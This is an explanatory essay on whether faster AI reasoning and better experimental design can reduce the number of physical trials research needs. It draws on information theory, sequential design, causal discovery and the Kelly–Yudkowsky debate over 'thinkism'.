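# Can faster reasoning and better planning reduce the number of physical experiments in science and engineering?

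## What a trial is, and the two ways thinking could save time

Experimental research alternates between thought and physical work. A researcher decides what to try, sets it up, waits for the cells to grow or the metal to crack, reads the result and decides again. Artificial intelligence (AI) can take over much of the deciding. People have long argued about how much that would speed up the whole process. The answer depends largely on how many times the researcher has to wait, which people seldom count.

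Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, gave a sceptical answer in *Thinkism* (2008). He was attacking a prediction about the "Singularity", a supposed moment when machines smarter than people start improving themselves and solve one technical problem after another. In the scenario he quotes, a new AI works out how to design proteins in a few hours, orders some from online laboratories and has the beginnings of nanotechnology two days later. Kelly calls this mistake thinkism, the belief that enough thought will solve any problem. "No amount of thinkism will discover how the cell ages," he wrote, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Experiments to produce them would take days, months or years, since a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles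 without a collider.

Kelly says AI will speed up science, he hopes by a lot, but he rules out a burst of discoveries in the first day or year. Nine years later, Kelly (2017) still listed the idea that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems among the assumptions that lack evidence.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, accepts that science needs experiments but disputes how many. It gives four ways to speed them up: run each one faster, run it more efficiently, run many in parallel, and choose the most useful ones. It conjectures that, by choosing better, a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn. It gives no calculation for this hundredfold difference and supports it only indirectly, by noting that ancient civilisations had the materials for a hot-air balloon but apparently never built one, and that in one study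 half the respondents recognised Napoleon in a portrait of six by seven pixels, about 168 bits of data.

The portrait is a better example than it first looks, though for a narrower claim. Those few pixels are enough because the viewer already knows what faces look like, and what Napoleon looks like. A small amount of new data goes a long way for someone who starts with the right knowledge. Whether anyone could have the right knowledge about ageing cells before doing the experiments is just what Kelly doubts. (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since pushed the reply further and argued that thought can replace many tests outright, while Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, counts the slowness of the physical world among several factors that limit what intelligence can do.)

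### Trials, rounds and campaigns

"Experiment" can mean one reaction in a test tube or ten years of work, so this report uses three more precise terms. A trial is one physical experiment or test, run once under one set of conditions. A round is a set of trials that start together and whose results all come in before anyone chooses the next set. A campaign is all the rounds run to answer one question or reach one design goal.

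*Bayesian Optimization over Multiple Experimental Fidelities Accelerates Automated Discovery of Drug Molecules* describes a campaign to find molecules that block histone deacetylases, a family of enzymes. For the first round, an algorithm picked 261 molecules, each for a single measurement of how strongly it inhibited the enzyme, which makes 261 trials. It also picked 3,385 molecules for docking, a computer calculation of how well a molecule fits its target. The docking calculations are not trials because they involve no physical experiment. The campaign ran two rounds in a month, including weekends off and an unplanned pause to repair an instrument.

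Computer calculations such as docking count here as thinking, not as trials. A reader commenting on the republication of Kelly's essay objected that once a model captures enough of reality, experimenting on the model *is* thinking. But Kelly had already pointed out in the essay that someone has to check the model against the real thing, at the real thing's pace. The total includes those checks as trials, so leaving out the calculations doesn't decide the argument by definition.

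Within a round, the experimenter commits to every trial before seeing any result. Between rounds, the experimenter can use the results to change the plan, which is called sequential design. *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952) traces the idea to factory inspection. An inspector draws a small sample from a batch and counts the defective items. The batch passes if there are very few and fails if there are many. If the count is in between, the inspector draws a second sample. Because clear cases end early, a well-chosen plan of this kind can reach the same reliability with a considerably smaller sample on average. The inspector decides only whether to continue. In the general problem, as defined in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, 1973), the experimenter also chooses the next experiment, and this gives a good planner many more options.

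### What a trial is worth

Suppose a catalyst in a reactor stops working after a week. Either an impurity in the gas poisoned it or the heat damaged it. An engineer with no reason to favour either explanation gives each a probability of 50%. These starting probabilities are called the prior.

The engineer then runs a fresh catalyst on purified gas for a week. Trials are noisy: if the impurity is to blame, the catalyst will survive nine times in ten, and if the heat is to blame, it will still survive one time in ten. It survives. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the new odds:

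new odds = old odds × (chance of this result if the impurity is to blame ÷ chance of this result if the heat is)

The odds were 1 to 1 and the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, so the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of the impurity, a probability of 90%. If a second trial gives the same result, the odds become 81 to 1, a probability of almost 99%.

How much did each trial teach? Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, built an answer on Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Shannon's measure of uncertainty, the entropy, is

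H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible answers and p is the probability of each. Two equally likely answers carry one bit of uncertainty. At 90% against 10%, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits. The information yield of the first trial is the difference, 0.53 bits. The second trial, identical to the first, yields only 0.37 bits, because less was left to learn.

Because the measure depends on the prior, it can also be used to value prior knowledge. Another engineer, who has read the records of many similar reactors, might start at 9 to 1 in favour of the impurity, which is where the first engineer stood after a week of testing. The reading would have saved exactly one trial. But if the records had pointed to heat at 9 to 1 when the impurity was really to blame, the reading would have added a trial, because the engineer would need one surviving catalyst just to get back to even odds.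 Priors therefore have to be accurate as well as confident to produce the saving suggested in *Think Twice*.

Some experiments yield far more information than others. In *Bridging the Gap*, Beal (2015) gives the example of engineering a microbe to produce five enzymes, each with its own promoter (a stretch of DNA that controls how actively a gene is read). The choices of promoters, other control sequences, gene order and gene direction allow about 38 trillion designs. Finding out which of ten promoters one enzyme needs yields 3.3 bits of information. Screening ten billion arbitrarily chosen designs yields only 0.0004 bits, because they are a tiny fraction of the total.

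### The accounting

Two lines of arithmetic connect all this to the calendar:

trials = rounds × trials per round

time = rounds × (duration of a trial + set-up + deliberation)

Set-up is the physical preparation, such as making the sample. Deliberation is everything between having the results and knowing what to do next. Beal uses nearly the same calculation for biological engineering, multiplying the number of cycles by the time to design, build and test.

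Take a campaign of thirty rounds. Each needs a 10-day test, set-up included, and 4 days of deliberation.

| | Rounds | Days per round | Total days | Times faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 30 | 14 | 420 | 1 |
| Instant deliberation | 30 | 10 | 300 | 1.4 |
| Better choices, deliberation still 4 days | 10 | 14 | 140 | 3 |
| Instant deliberation and better choices | 10 | 10 | 100 | 4.2 |

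Faster reasoning saves only the time between tests, so even instant reasoning would speed up the work by a factor of only 1.4. Better planning removes whole rounds, including their tests, and the resulting speedup multiplies the one from faster reasoning.

The most that faster reasoning can speed up a campaign depends on how long the test takes. If the test took an hour and deliberation still took 4 days, instant deliberation would make the campaign 97 times faster. If the test took a year, the gain would be about 1%. Kelly chose examples with long tests, especially ageing, and in those cases he is right that faster thinking would save little time.

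Better planning can save time even if it is slow. If choosing well took 10 days before every round instead of 4, ten rounds would last 200 days, less than half the original 420. The two gains therefore overlap a little, because a fast reasoner can use its speed to consider more options within the same gap and so reduce the number of rounds. But the example assumes the fall from thirty rounds to ten. A sceptic can reject that assumption, and arithmetic can't determine how far the number would really fall.

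In drug discovery, for example, chemists work in rounds of designing molecules, making them, testing them and analysing the results. *Query Matters* reports that making a new molecule takes about six reaction steps on average, and that one day per step is a significant underestimate; tests inside a large company then take up to a week. Bio-IT World's *Building a Tech-Enabled Drug Discovery Pipeline at AstraZeneca* (2022) puts a full round at four to six weeks. Ryu's *Toward Accelerating the Entire Design–Make–Test Cycle with AI* splits an illustrative 35-day round into 2 days of design, 21 of making, 10 of testing and 2 of learning from the results. Making design a hundred times faster would shorten that round by about 6%. If learning were also instant, the round would still take about 31 days.

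Beal explains why figures like these understate the importance of design. Within one round, design takes minutes or hours, while building and testing take days or weeks. But a poor design can waste the whole round, and the lost time is then counted as building and testing. If wasted rounds are counted as design time instead, design may turn out to be the longest stage. *Augmenting DMTA using predictive AI modelling at AstraZeneca* (2024), by the company's own researchers, presents AI as a way to save this time by reaching a drug candidate in fewer cycles.

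Kavalsky, Hegde and colleagues (2022), in *By how much can closed-loop frameworks accelerate computational materials discovery?*, measured each source of time savings separately in a search for catalysts. Their "experiments" were quantum-mechanical simulations, but each took many hours and needed a researcher to look after it, so the same accounting applies to physical experiments. Automation cut the time to prepare one structure from 16 minutes to 2 seconds, which barely affected the total. The larger saving came from cutting the time per calculation from 72 hours to 20, partly by removing the hours when a finished job sat waiting for someone to notice it, and partly by using better starting guesses, which shortened the run itself. An algorithm that chose each candidate based on earlier results found all the suitable catalysts in a set of about 300 with a third of the evaluations that random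 search needed. Together, these changes made the search about ten times faster.

The threefold part happens to match the fall from thirty rounds to ten in the table, but it is a saving over random search. Kavalsky and colleagues concede that researchers use what they know rather than searching at random. The saving over a competent chemist would probably be smaller, and how much smaller matters a great deal to the argument with Kelly.

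### Three questions that people run together

Reducing experimentation with AI can mean fewer trials per answer, less calendar time, or fewer trials in total. A change can improve one of these and worsen another.

Running fewer trials doesn't always save time. Thirty rounds of 14 days, with one trial in each, take 420 days. A laboratory that buys more equipment and runs twenty trials at a time might need only five rounds, finishing in 70 days but using 100 trials. A planner who chooses one trial at a time more carefully might need only 20 trials, but if each round takes 28 days, the project lasts 560 days. Kavalsky and colleagues also separate project time from researcher time. Automation that frees a scientist's afternoon may not make the project finish sooner.

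The number of experiments people run depends partly on how many questions they ask. A laboratory that answers four questions a year at 30 trials each runs 120 trials. If better planning cuts this to 10 trials per question, the laboratory may decide that twenty questions are now worth asking, and it will run 200. A rising number of experiments is therefore not evidence that planning hasn't improved. The test of the *Think Twice* conjecture is the number of trials per question answered, compared with the number a capable researcher would have needed for the same question.

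## How many trials a question needs at the least

Chemists know that exactly one of their 1,000 bottles of a reagent is contaminated. A test strip turns red if the liquid on it contains the contaminant. The minimum number of strips that guarantees finding the bottle is the same for every experimenter, however clever. Most research questions are messier, but they also have a minimum number of trials that cleverness can't reduce.

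### Ten tests or five hundred

A strip has two possible outcomes, so two strips can produce four different sequences of results, and k strips can produce 2ᵏ. Nine strips can produce only 512 sequences, too few to tell 1,000 bottles apart, while ten can produce 1,024. No procedure can therefore guarantee an answer in fewer than ten tests.

Entropy, the measure of uncertainty from the previous section, gives the same number. When n answers are equally likely, their entropy is log₂ n, so the entropy for the 1,000 bottles is log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) showed that this is the highest entropy n answers can have, and that any unevenness in the probabilities lowers it. The same holds for the outcomes of a test, so a strip with two outcomes can yield at most one bit, and only if red and white are equally likely beforehand.

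The laboratory can halve the number of possible bottles with each test. It first tests a mixture of drops from 500 of the 1,000 bottles, then a mixture from 250 of the 500 that remain, and continues until one bottle is left.

If mixing dilutes the contaminant too much for the strip to detect, the laboratory has to test bottles singly. The first test will almost certainly come out white, so its expected information gain (the average yield, which the laboratory can work out in advance) is only 0.011 bits. The search will take 999 tests in the worst case and about 500 on average. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the general formula for the average:

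average trials = (number of candidates + 1) ÷ (number of acceptable candidates + 1)

Finding one particular bottle among 1,000 takes an average of 1,001 ÷ 2, or 500.5, trials. An engineer who would accept any of ten good designs among 1,000 needs an average of 1,001 ÷ 11, or 91, trials.

In the worst case, testing mixed samples takes 10 trials and testing them one at a time takes 999, so the hundredfold saving conjectured in *Think Twice* is possible in principle. But someone has to think of mixing the samples, and the chemistry has to allow one test to check hundreds of candidates at once.

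An ideal test halves the probability, which may be spread very unevenly over the candidates. Shannon works through a source that produces four letters with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Suppose these are the probabilities of four possible faults in a machine. Checking the most likely fault halves the probability, and if that fault is absent, checking the second most likely halves what remains. Going down the list this way takes 1.75 checks on average, exactly the entropy, while four equally likely faults would take 2. The saving depends on the probabilities being right. If the faults are really equally common, the same order of checks takes 2.25 on average, so the mechanic would have done better to assume they were equally likely.

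Prior knowledge saves the most trials when the tests are least informative. If delivery records cut the suspect bottles from 1,000 to 100, the minimum number of tests falls from ten to seven when mixtures can be tested, while the average falls from about 500 to about 50 when bottles are tested one at a time.

The minimum of ten also assumes a test with two outcomes. An instrument with 32 distinguishable readings can yield up to five bits, so two readings could in principle separate 1,024 hypotheses. This works only if different hypotheses predict different readings. A photograph of the bottles contains millions of bits, but it can't help identify contaminated liquid that looks like any other.

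### Tests that are sometimes wrong

Shannon considers a telegraph line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and garbles one in a hundred. The line transmits 919 bits of information a second. Subtracting the ten errors would give 990, which is too high because the receiver doesn't know which symbols are wrong. A line so noisy that its output is pure chance transmits no information, even though it still gets half the symbols right.

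The same calculation applies to a noisy test. If a yes/no test gives the wrong result with probability p, whichever answer is true, it can yield at most 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) is the entropy of two possibilities with probabilities p and 1 − p. A test that is right 90% of the time yields at most 0.53 bits, as much as the first catalyst trial in the previous section. Telling 1,000 hypotheses apart takes 9.97 bits, so it needs at least about 19 such tests (9.97 / 0.53).

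| How often the test is right | Most bits per test | Minimum tests for 1,000 hypotheses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 1 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 11 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 53 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 343 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

A small error rate adds few tests, but the number needed rises quickly near the bottom of the table. Once a test is only slightly better than a coin toss, halving its advantage roughly quadruples the number of tests needed.

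Repeating the same trial, as the engineer did with the catalyst, yields less information each time. When there are many hypotheses, a searcher trying to get down to 19 trials can avoid this by dividing them differently each time. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) analyses this method for a search along an ordered list, such as a list of doses. The searcher starts by giving every position the same probability, tests at the point that splits the total probability in half, revises the probabilities and repeats. If the test is right 90% of the time, each result multiplies the probabilities on one side by 1.8 and those on the other by 0.2. No probability ever drops to zero, so later results can correct a misleading one.

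*Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) notes that, for long lists, an average of about log n ÷ (1 − H(p)) tests is both necessary and sufficient to make the chance of error vanish. A list of 1,000 is short enough that requiring high confidence adds noticeably to the total. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves a lower bound with a separate term for this. With tests that are right 90% of the time and 99% confidence in the answer, the bound is roughly 24 tests, and each further tenfold cut in the risk of error adds fewer than three. An older method, whose guarantee Gretta and Price quote, needs at most about 37 tests on average.

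The obvious alternative is to ask the ten halving questions from the noise-free search and repeat each one until its answer seems reliable. To be 99% confident that all ten answers are right, the experimenter needs a best-of-nine vote on each question. This takes around 55 tests if each vote stops once five results agree, and 90 if every vote runs to nine. With the same strips and the same noise, better reasoning about which test to run therefore saves at least a third of the tests. It can't save much more, because the number of tests is already close to the minimum.

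Real noise is often harder to deal with, because it can depend on how close a trial is to the answer. Gretta and Price give the example of finding the dose of a substance that kills half of a population. Far from that dose, nearly all the animals die or nearly all survive, so a few are enough to show whether the dose is too high or too low. Close to it, each animal is almost as likely to die as to survive. They aim for a dose that is near enough, because finding the exact one could take an enormous number of trials.

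Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active sequential hypothesis testing*, prove that the limit still holds when the experimenter can also choose among different kinds of test after every result, as in the general problem that Chernoff defined. For any set of available tests, no strategy can exceed a certain number of bits per trial on average, however it adapts. Except in special cases, they can only place this maximum between an upper and a lower bound. Most real research questions therefore have a minimum number of trials that nobody can calculate exactly.

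### Measuring a number

Many trials measure a quantity rather than pick from a list. If single measurements scatter around the true value with standard deviation σ, the average of n independent measurements has a standard error, or typical distance from the truth, of

standard error = σ ÷ √n

Ten times the precision therefore takes a hundred times as many measurements. This square law, shown at the bottom of the table, is why clinical trials of drugs with small effects need thousands of patients.

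The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago, measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavy and short-lived relative of the electron, by counting the positrons that muons emit when they decay. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (Abi, Albahri and colleagues, 2021) reported the first result, which used 15.4 billion positrons and had a statistical uncertainty of 434 parts per billion. By the end, the experiment had analysed about 308 billion positrons, according to *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026). Twenty times the data should shrink the uncertainty by a factor of √20, to 97 parts per billion, and the reported figure is 98.

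Data collection ran from 2018 to 2023. Halving the statistical uncertainty again with the same apparatus would take four times as many positrons in total, or about 18 more years at the same average rate. Counting them more intelligently would not change that.

But intelligence did help reduce systematic errors, which averaging doesn't remove because all the measurements share them. The team reduced these errors partly by replacing damaged resistors and adding a system that cut both the swaying of the beam and the loss of muons about fivefold. It also traced one bias to the detectors' power supplies, which needed a few microseconds to recover after each hit, and corrected its earlier results by 40 to 60 parts per billion. The correction improved data that were already years old, although the team ran extra laser tests to confirm the explanation.

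A much larger gain came decades earlier, from a change of design. The second muon experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reached a precision of 270 parts per million, and the third reached 7. The third experiment stored its muons at a "magic" momentum, at which the electric field that keeps the beam together doesn't disturb the muons' spin. The design had other improvements too, so the magic momentum doesn't explain the whole gain. Getting the same 39-fold gain from repetition alone would have taken about 1,500 times as many decays. The √n law holds for a given σ, and a good idea can lower σ if someone builds the apparatus it requires.

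### Finding out what causes what

Suppose a biologist wants to know which of 1,024 genes directly influence which others. Observing them isn't enough, because when two genes rise and fall together, either could be influencing the other. The standard remedy is to set one gene's activity at random, which cuts it off from its usual causes. If another gene's activity still follows it, the first must influence the second. But the same experiment hides whatever normally influences the randomised gene.

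Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculate how many experiments it takes to find all the causal relations among N variables. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, the worst case requires N − 1 experiments, and using earlier results to choose the next experiment doesn't reduce that number. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, the worst case requires log₂ N + 1 (rounded down when N is not a power of two). For 1,024 genes, that means 1,023 experiments when randomising one gene at a time and 11 when randomising any number.

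Eight genes, A to H, are enough to show how this works. For every pair of genes, the biologist needs at least one experiment that randomises one of the two and leaves the other alone. Randomising half the genes at a time covers the most pairs:

- first A, B, C and D
- then A, B, E and F
- then A, C, E and G

The three experiments now cover every pair of genes, but all of them randomised A, so none could show whether another gene influences A. A fourth experiment, which randomises nothing, settles this by recording which genes vary together, so four experiments are enough instead of seven.

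Planning saves fewer experiments when the equipment limits how many variables each one can randomise. By Eberhardt and colleagues' formula for this case, a limit of 16 genes per experiment raises the worst case for 1,024 genes from 11 experiments to 191.

The theorem assumes that no unmeasured factor influences two of the variables, that there are no feedback loops, and that the way the samples were selected doesn't distort the relations. Gene regulation, however, has many feedback loops. The proof also assumes that each experiment reveals perfectly which variables are statistically independent, which in practice takes many samples. Eberhardt and colleagues call their limits "combinatorial rather than statistical". An "experiment" in the theorem is therefore a whole batch of trials in this report's terms, and going from 1,023 batches to 11 doesn't mean running 93 times fewer trials if each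 batch has to be much larger. If the biologist already knows that some genes can't influence others, the worst case no longer applies and fewer experiments may be enough.

### Why savings need structure

In a search for a better alloy or recipe, each trial usually tests one candidate. A strategy can then reduce the number of trials only if the results help predict how untested candidates will perform.

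This is the idea behind the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s. If every possible way of assigning results to candidates is equally likely, all search methods that never repeat a trial perform equally well on average, because the results so far carry no information about the rest. As Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, a method that heads towards good results does no better, on this average, than one that heads towards bad ones. The 500 tests for single bottles are an example. Without any clue about which bottle is contaminated, even a brilliant chemist would need just as many.

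Wolpert concludes from this result that a method does well to the extent that it matches the problems it is used on. He says explicitly that he isn't recommending the assumption that all problems are equally likely, so the result doesn't prove that intelligence can't reduce the number of experiments.

Real problems are not like the average. Igel and Toussaint explain that, for a set of equally likely problems, the no-free-lunch theorem holds only if shuffling the results among the candidates always produces another problem in the set. Even a limit on how sharply results can differ between neighbouring candidates breaks this condition. Bread baked at 200 degrees, for example, is much like bread baked at 201, so bakers don't need to plan for a shuffled version in which one loaf is perfect and the other is burnt. For quantities that vary continuously, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum*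 (2014) finds that the theorem fails except in a few extreme cases.

Knowing the structure of a problem can greatly reduce the number of trials it needs. Suppose an oven has 1,000 settings and the quality of the bread rises steadily to a single peak and then falls. Testing two neighbouring settings in the middle shows which side the peak is on. Repeating this in the remaining half each time finds the best setting in about twenty trials instead of 500, provided there is no noise. But the baker has to know, or guess correctly, that there is only one peak. If there are two, the same procedure may end on the lower one without any sign of error. Wolpert makes the more general point that knowing the world has some structure doesn't justify a particular method, because the experimenter needs to know which structure it has.

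### Each new variable multiplies the candidates

Structure becomes more important as the number of variables grows. If a recipe has d variables and each can take k values, there are kᵈ combinations. With ten values each, three variables make 1,000 combinations, six make a million and ten make ten billion. This growth, known as the curse of dimensionality, is why Beal's five-enzyme microbe has so many possible designs.

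The uncertainty grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. Each ten-valued variable adds only 3.3 bits, so ten variables make about 33 bits, and 34 tests that each ruled out half of the remaining recipes would be enough. But the search is slow because each trial checks only one of the ten billion recipes, and almost all of them are wrong.

Even when results vary smoothly with the settings, the number of trials needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Suppose each trial is enough to determine the result at any setting where every variable is within a tenth of its range from the tested value. Covering one variable then takes 5 trials. Covering six takes 5⁶, or 15,625, and covering ten takes nearly 10 million.

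Stronger assumptions reduce the number of trials much further. If the effects of the variables add up, the experimenter can find the best value of each one separately. Six variables with ten values each then take 55 trials, one for the starting recipe and nine for changes to each variable, instead of up to a million. If only two of the six matter and the experimenter knows which, there are 100 combinations to consider, even if the two interact. A chemist who understands a reaction well enough to make such assumptions could save thousands of trials. But that understanding could also mislead, because an experimenter who changed one variable at a time would miss a catalyst that works only at high temperature and low pressure together.

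### What thought can change

For questions with a list of possible answers, all this comes down to one division:

minimum trials ≈ bits of uncertainty in the prior ÷ most bits one trial can yield

Reasoning can reduce the initial uncertainty by using existing knowledge to identify unlikely answers before any trial. It can also bring the information gained from each trial closer to the maximum, by choosing tests that split the probability well among the possible outcomes. It can't raise the maximum for a given apparatus, which depends on the noise and on how many different outcomes the apparatus can show. Better apparatus can raise it, but has to be designed, built and tested.

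The number of trials that better planning could save therefore depends on how well researchers plan now, so Kelly and his critics can both be right about different laboratories. If a test is right 90% of the time and researchers already get 0.4 bits of information from each trial, perfect planning could cut their trials by only a quarter. If they get 0.05 bits, it could cut them by a factor of more than ten.

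The top line has no such limit, because a reasoner whose prior already singles out the right answer needs no trials. Information theory therefore can't rule out Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that thought could replace many tests. But such a prior is reliably correct only if it rests on evidence that somebody has already gathered, and Kelly denies that this evidence exists for ageing. Whether he is right depends on how much information remains to be extracted from existing data.

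## Learning more from data already collected

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people extract only a tiny part of the information in their data. He makes this argument in *That Alien Message* (2008), which is mostly a short story. In it, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in what looks like a binary code. They stop after seven weeks, having sent about half a megabyte. The people receiving the data have an average IQ of 140 and ten years until the next batch. They work out that each batch is a picture of a universe with five dimensions, and the fifth picture is almost exactly what they expect.

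Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity comes from matter curving space and time, by the third frame. Three frames matter because two give only a speed, and a third shows whether the speed is changing. At thirty frames a second, the apple falls 1.1 centimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second.

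He accepts that each observation can rule out only so much, but he thinks human scientists are nowhere near that limit.

### Considering a theory and confirming it

Yudkowsky claims only that general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme that starts with every hypothesis a computer could express and halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit needed to write it down, so general relativity has some weight before the first video frame arrives.

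Suppose general relativity takes 20 more bits to write down than Newton's theory. It then starts at odds of about one to a million. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by how much better general relativity predicts the frames. Near the ground, the two theories' predictions for a falling apple differ by roughly one part in a billion. Over a centimetre of fall, that is a tenth of the width of a hydrogen atom. A webcam can't detect a difference that small, so the odds stay at about one to a million whether it records three frames or three million.

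In Yudkowsky's story, reasoning narrows the possible theories, but choosing between the last two takes new data. After a planet of geniuses has studied the first picture for a decade, two theories remain. The first 128 bits of the second picture, which arrive in two minutes, fit one theory and look nothing like what the other predicts. The humans later learn much of the aliens' physics from the aliens' papers, which report experiments that had already been run.

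### What the apple leaves open

In 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal responded to Yudkowsky in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Titotal argues that Yudkowsky's claim must be about deduction, because a monkey at a typewriter could produce the equations by chance without learning anything.

The first few frames reveal a lot. A single frame rules out every world that could not have produced it. If the apple has turned slightly by the second frame, the markings near its centre have moved further than those near its edge, and some have disappeared round the side, which suggests a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame makes it possible to estimate acceleration. After that, the information gained from each new frame falls quickly, and frame 21 adds little to the first 20.

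None of this shows that masses attract each other. Two apples dropped together fall side by side without visibly moving closer, which, if anything, counts against Newton's law. They do attract each other, but two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of only about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, enough to move each about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a distance ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish measured such a force in the 1790s, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

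Simpler laws than Newton's also fit the frames. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in view. Because the apple's distance from that centre barely changes, the frames can't show whether the force weakens with the square of the distance, with the cube or not at all. Yudkowsky suggested that a bent blade of grass might help, but its shape depends on its weight and stiffness, which the image doesn't show either.

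At the end, titotal reveals that both pictures in the essay, an apple and a field of grass, are computer graphics made by programs that contain neither Newton's law nor Einstein's.

The spaceship example is less damaging than titotal intends, because Einstein built general relativity on the idea that someone in a closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration. Seeing apples of different masses fall at the same rate is the kind of observation that suggests this idea. A reasoner who considered the spaceship would have taken a first step towards Einstein's theory, but would be no closer to having evidence for it.

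Another objection from readers of the essay was that Newton's theory should not be assumed to be the default. Solomonoff's scheme favors laws that are short to state, even if they are hard to calculate with, and to a mind used to curved geometry, Einstein's equation may be about as short as Newton's. In reply, titotal granted that general relativity was arguably the simplest account of everything Einstein knew, but that included the laws of electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, which are absent from three frames of an apple.

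Another objection was that a purely Newtonian universe might have no chemistry and therefore no apples, so an apple's existence is evidence about physics. This argument holds only if the reasoner knows the apple is real.

Others compared the number of bits in the known laws of physics, which might fit into a kilobyte, with the number in a few images, which hold megabytes. But a complete hypothesis also has to describe the camera, the planet and the apple, which probably takes far more bits than the laws do. Most of the information in the images would go towards determining the scene.

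One reader who shares Yudkowsky's wider view declined to defend the three frames, saying that nothing important depends on them. That seems right because, as titotal also says, no real AI would have so little data. It would start with the scientific literature, so the important question is how many answers the literature already contains.

### Ways to avoid a slow test

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book on the dangers of superhuman AI. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. But they argue that "the ability to think trades off against the need for experimental results", and they list six ways thinking can reduce that need.

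| Proposal | Effect on a campaign |
| --- | --- |
| Find the answer in earlier observations | Removes trials |
| Find a quicker test that is about as reliable | Shortens each trial |
| Run many quick, less reliable tests in parallel | Adds trials but saves time |
| Test many things at once and untangle the results | Raises the information yield of each trial |
| Build devices that experiment faster, such as one bacterium that makes every drug on a list | Shortens trials and set-up |
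| Build something that works whichever of the ten best guesses is true | Removes the trials that would have told the guesses apart |

Only two of the six proposals eliminate trials: searching earlier observations and building for every likely case. If ten guesses are equally likely, identifying the right one takes 3.3 bits of information, and a device that works in all ten cases removes the need to test for it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the builders of GPS satellites programmed them with two clocks, one that followed Einstein's theory and one that didn't. The satellites then served as the test, because their signals showed which clock was right. Such hedging is often impossible. For example, a drug company can't make one pill that works whichever of ten proteins causes a disease, unless a single molecule or mixture can safely act on all ten.

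Yudkowsky and Soares also compare software with space probes. Programmers run their code constantly and fix whatever breaks, because each trial takes almost no time or money. Probe builders get one launch, so they plan for years and pack in as many instruments as they can. People can evidently replace some trials with thought when trials are expensive enough. It is harder to tell how many more they could replace, since probe builders also test their hardware heavily on the ground.

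The other example, the Human Genome Project, is about faster measurement. Planners expected it to take fifteen years. It took thirteen, and researchers did most of the mapping in the last two, using better methods. The work sped up greatly at the end, but the project finished only two years early because the better methods arrived so late.

### Mercury's orbit and the 1919 eclipse

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that existing data can make a test unnecessary, and their main example is general relativity. In May 1919, British astronomers led by Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington photographed stars near the Sun during a total eclipse to see whether the Sun's gravity bent the starlight. Yudkowsky and Soares say that scientists had waited eight years for this test and lost nothing by waiting, because Mercury's orbit had already shown that the theory was right.

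Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, using observations dating back to 1697, found that it turned slightly faster than it should under Newton's theory. He put the excess at 38 arcseconds a century (the figure titotal uses), where an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. Later astronomers corrected it to 43, or about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit.

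Le Verrier had dealt with a similar problem in 1846, when he explained irregularities in the motion of Uranus by an unseen planet and calculated where it should be. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune there on the first night they looked. He explained Mercury's motion the same way, with a planet he called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades and never found it, because it doesn't exist. He had used the same reasoning on the same kind of data both times, and astronomers had to search the sky to learn which conclusion was right.

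Other explanations followed, including a cloud of dust near the Sun and a change to Newton's law that raised the power of the distance from 2 to 2.00000016. Einstein used the anomaly to test his own theory. An early version, in 1913, gave only 18 arcseconds. The final version, in November 1915, gave 43, and astronomers at the time put the observed value at 45, give or take 5. Records that were decades or centuries old counted against the early version and supported the final one, so neither test needed a new experiment.

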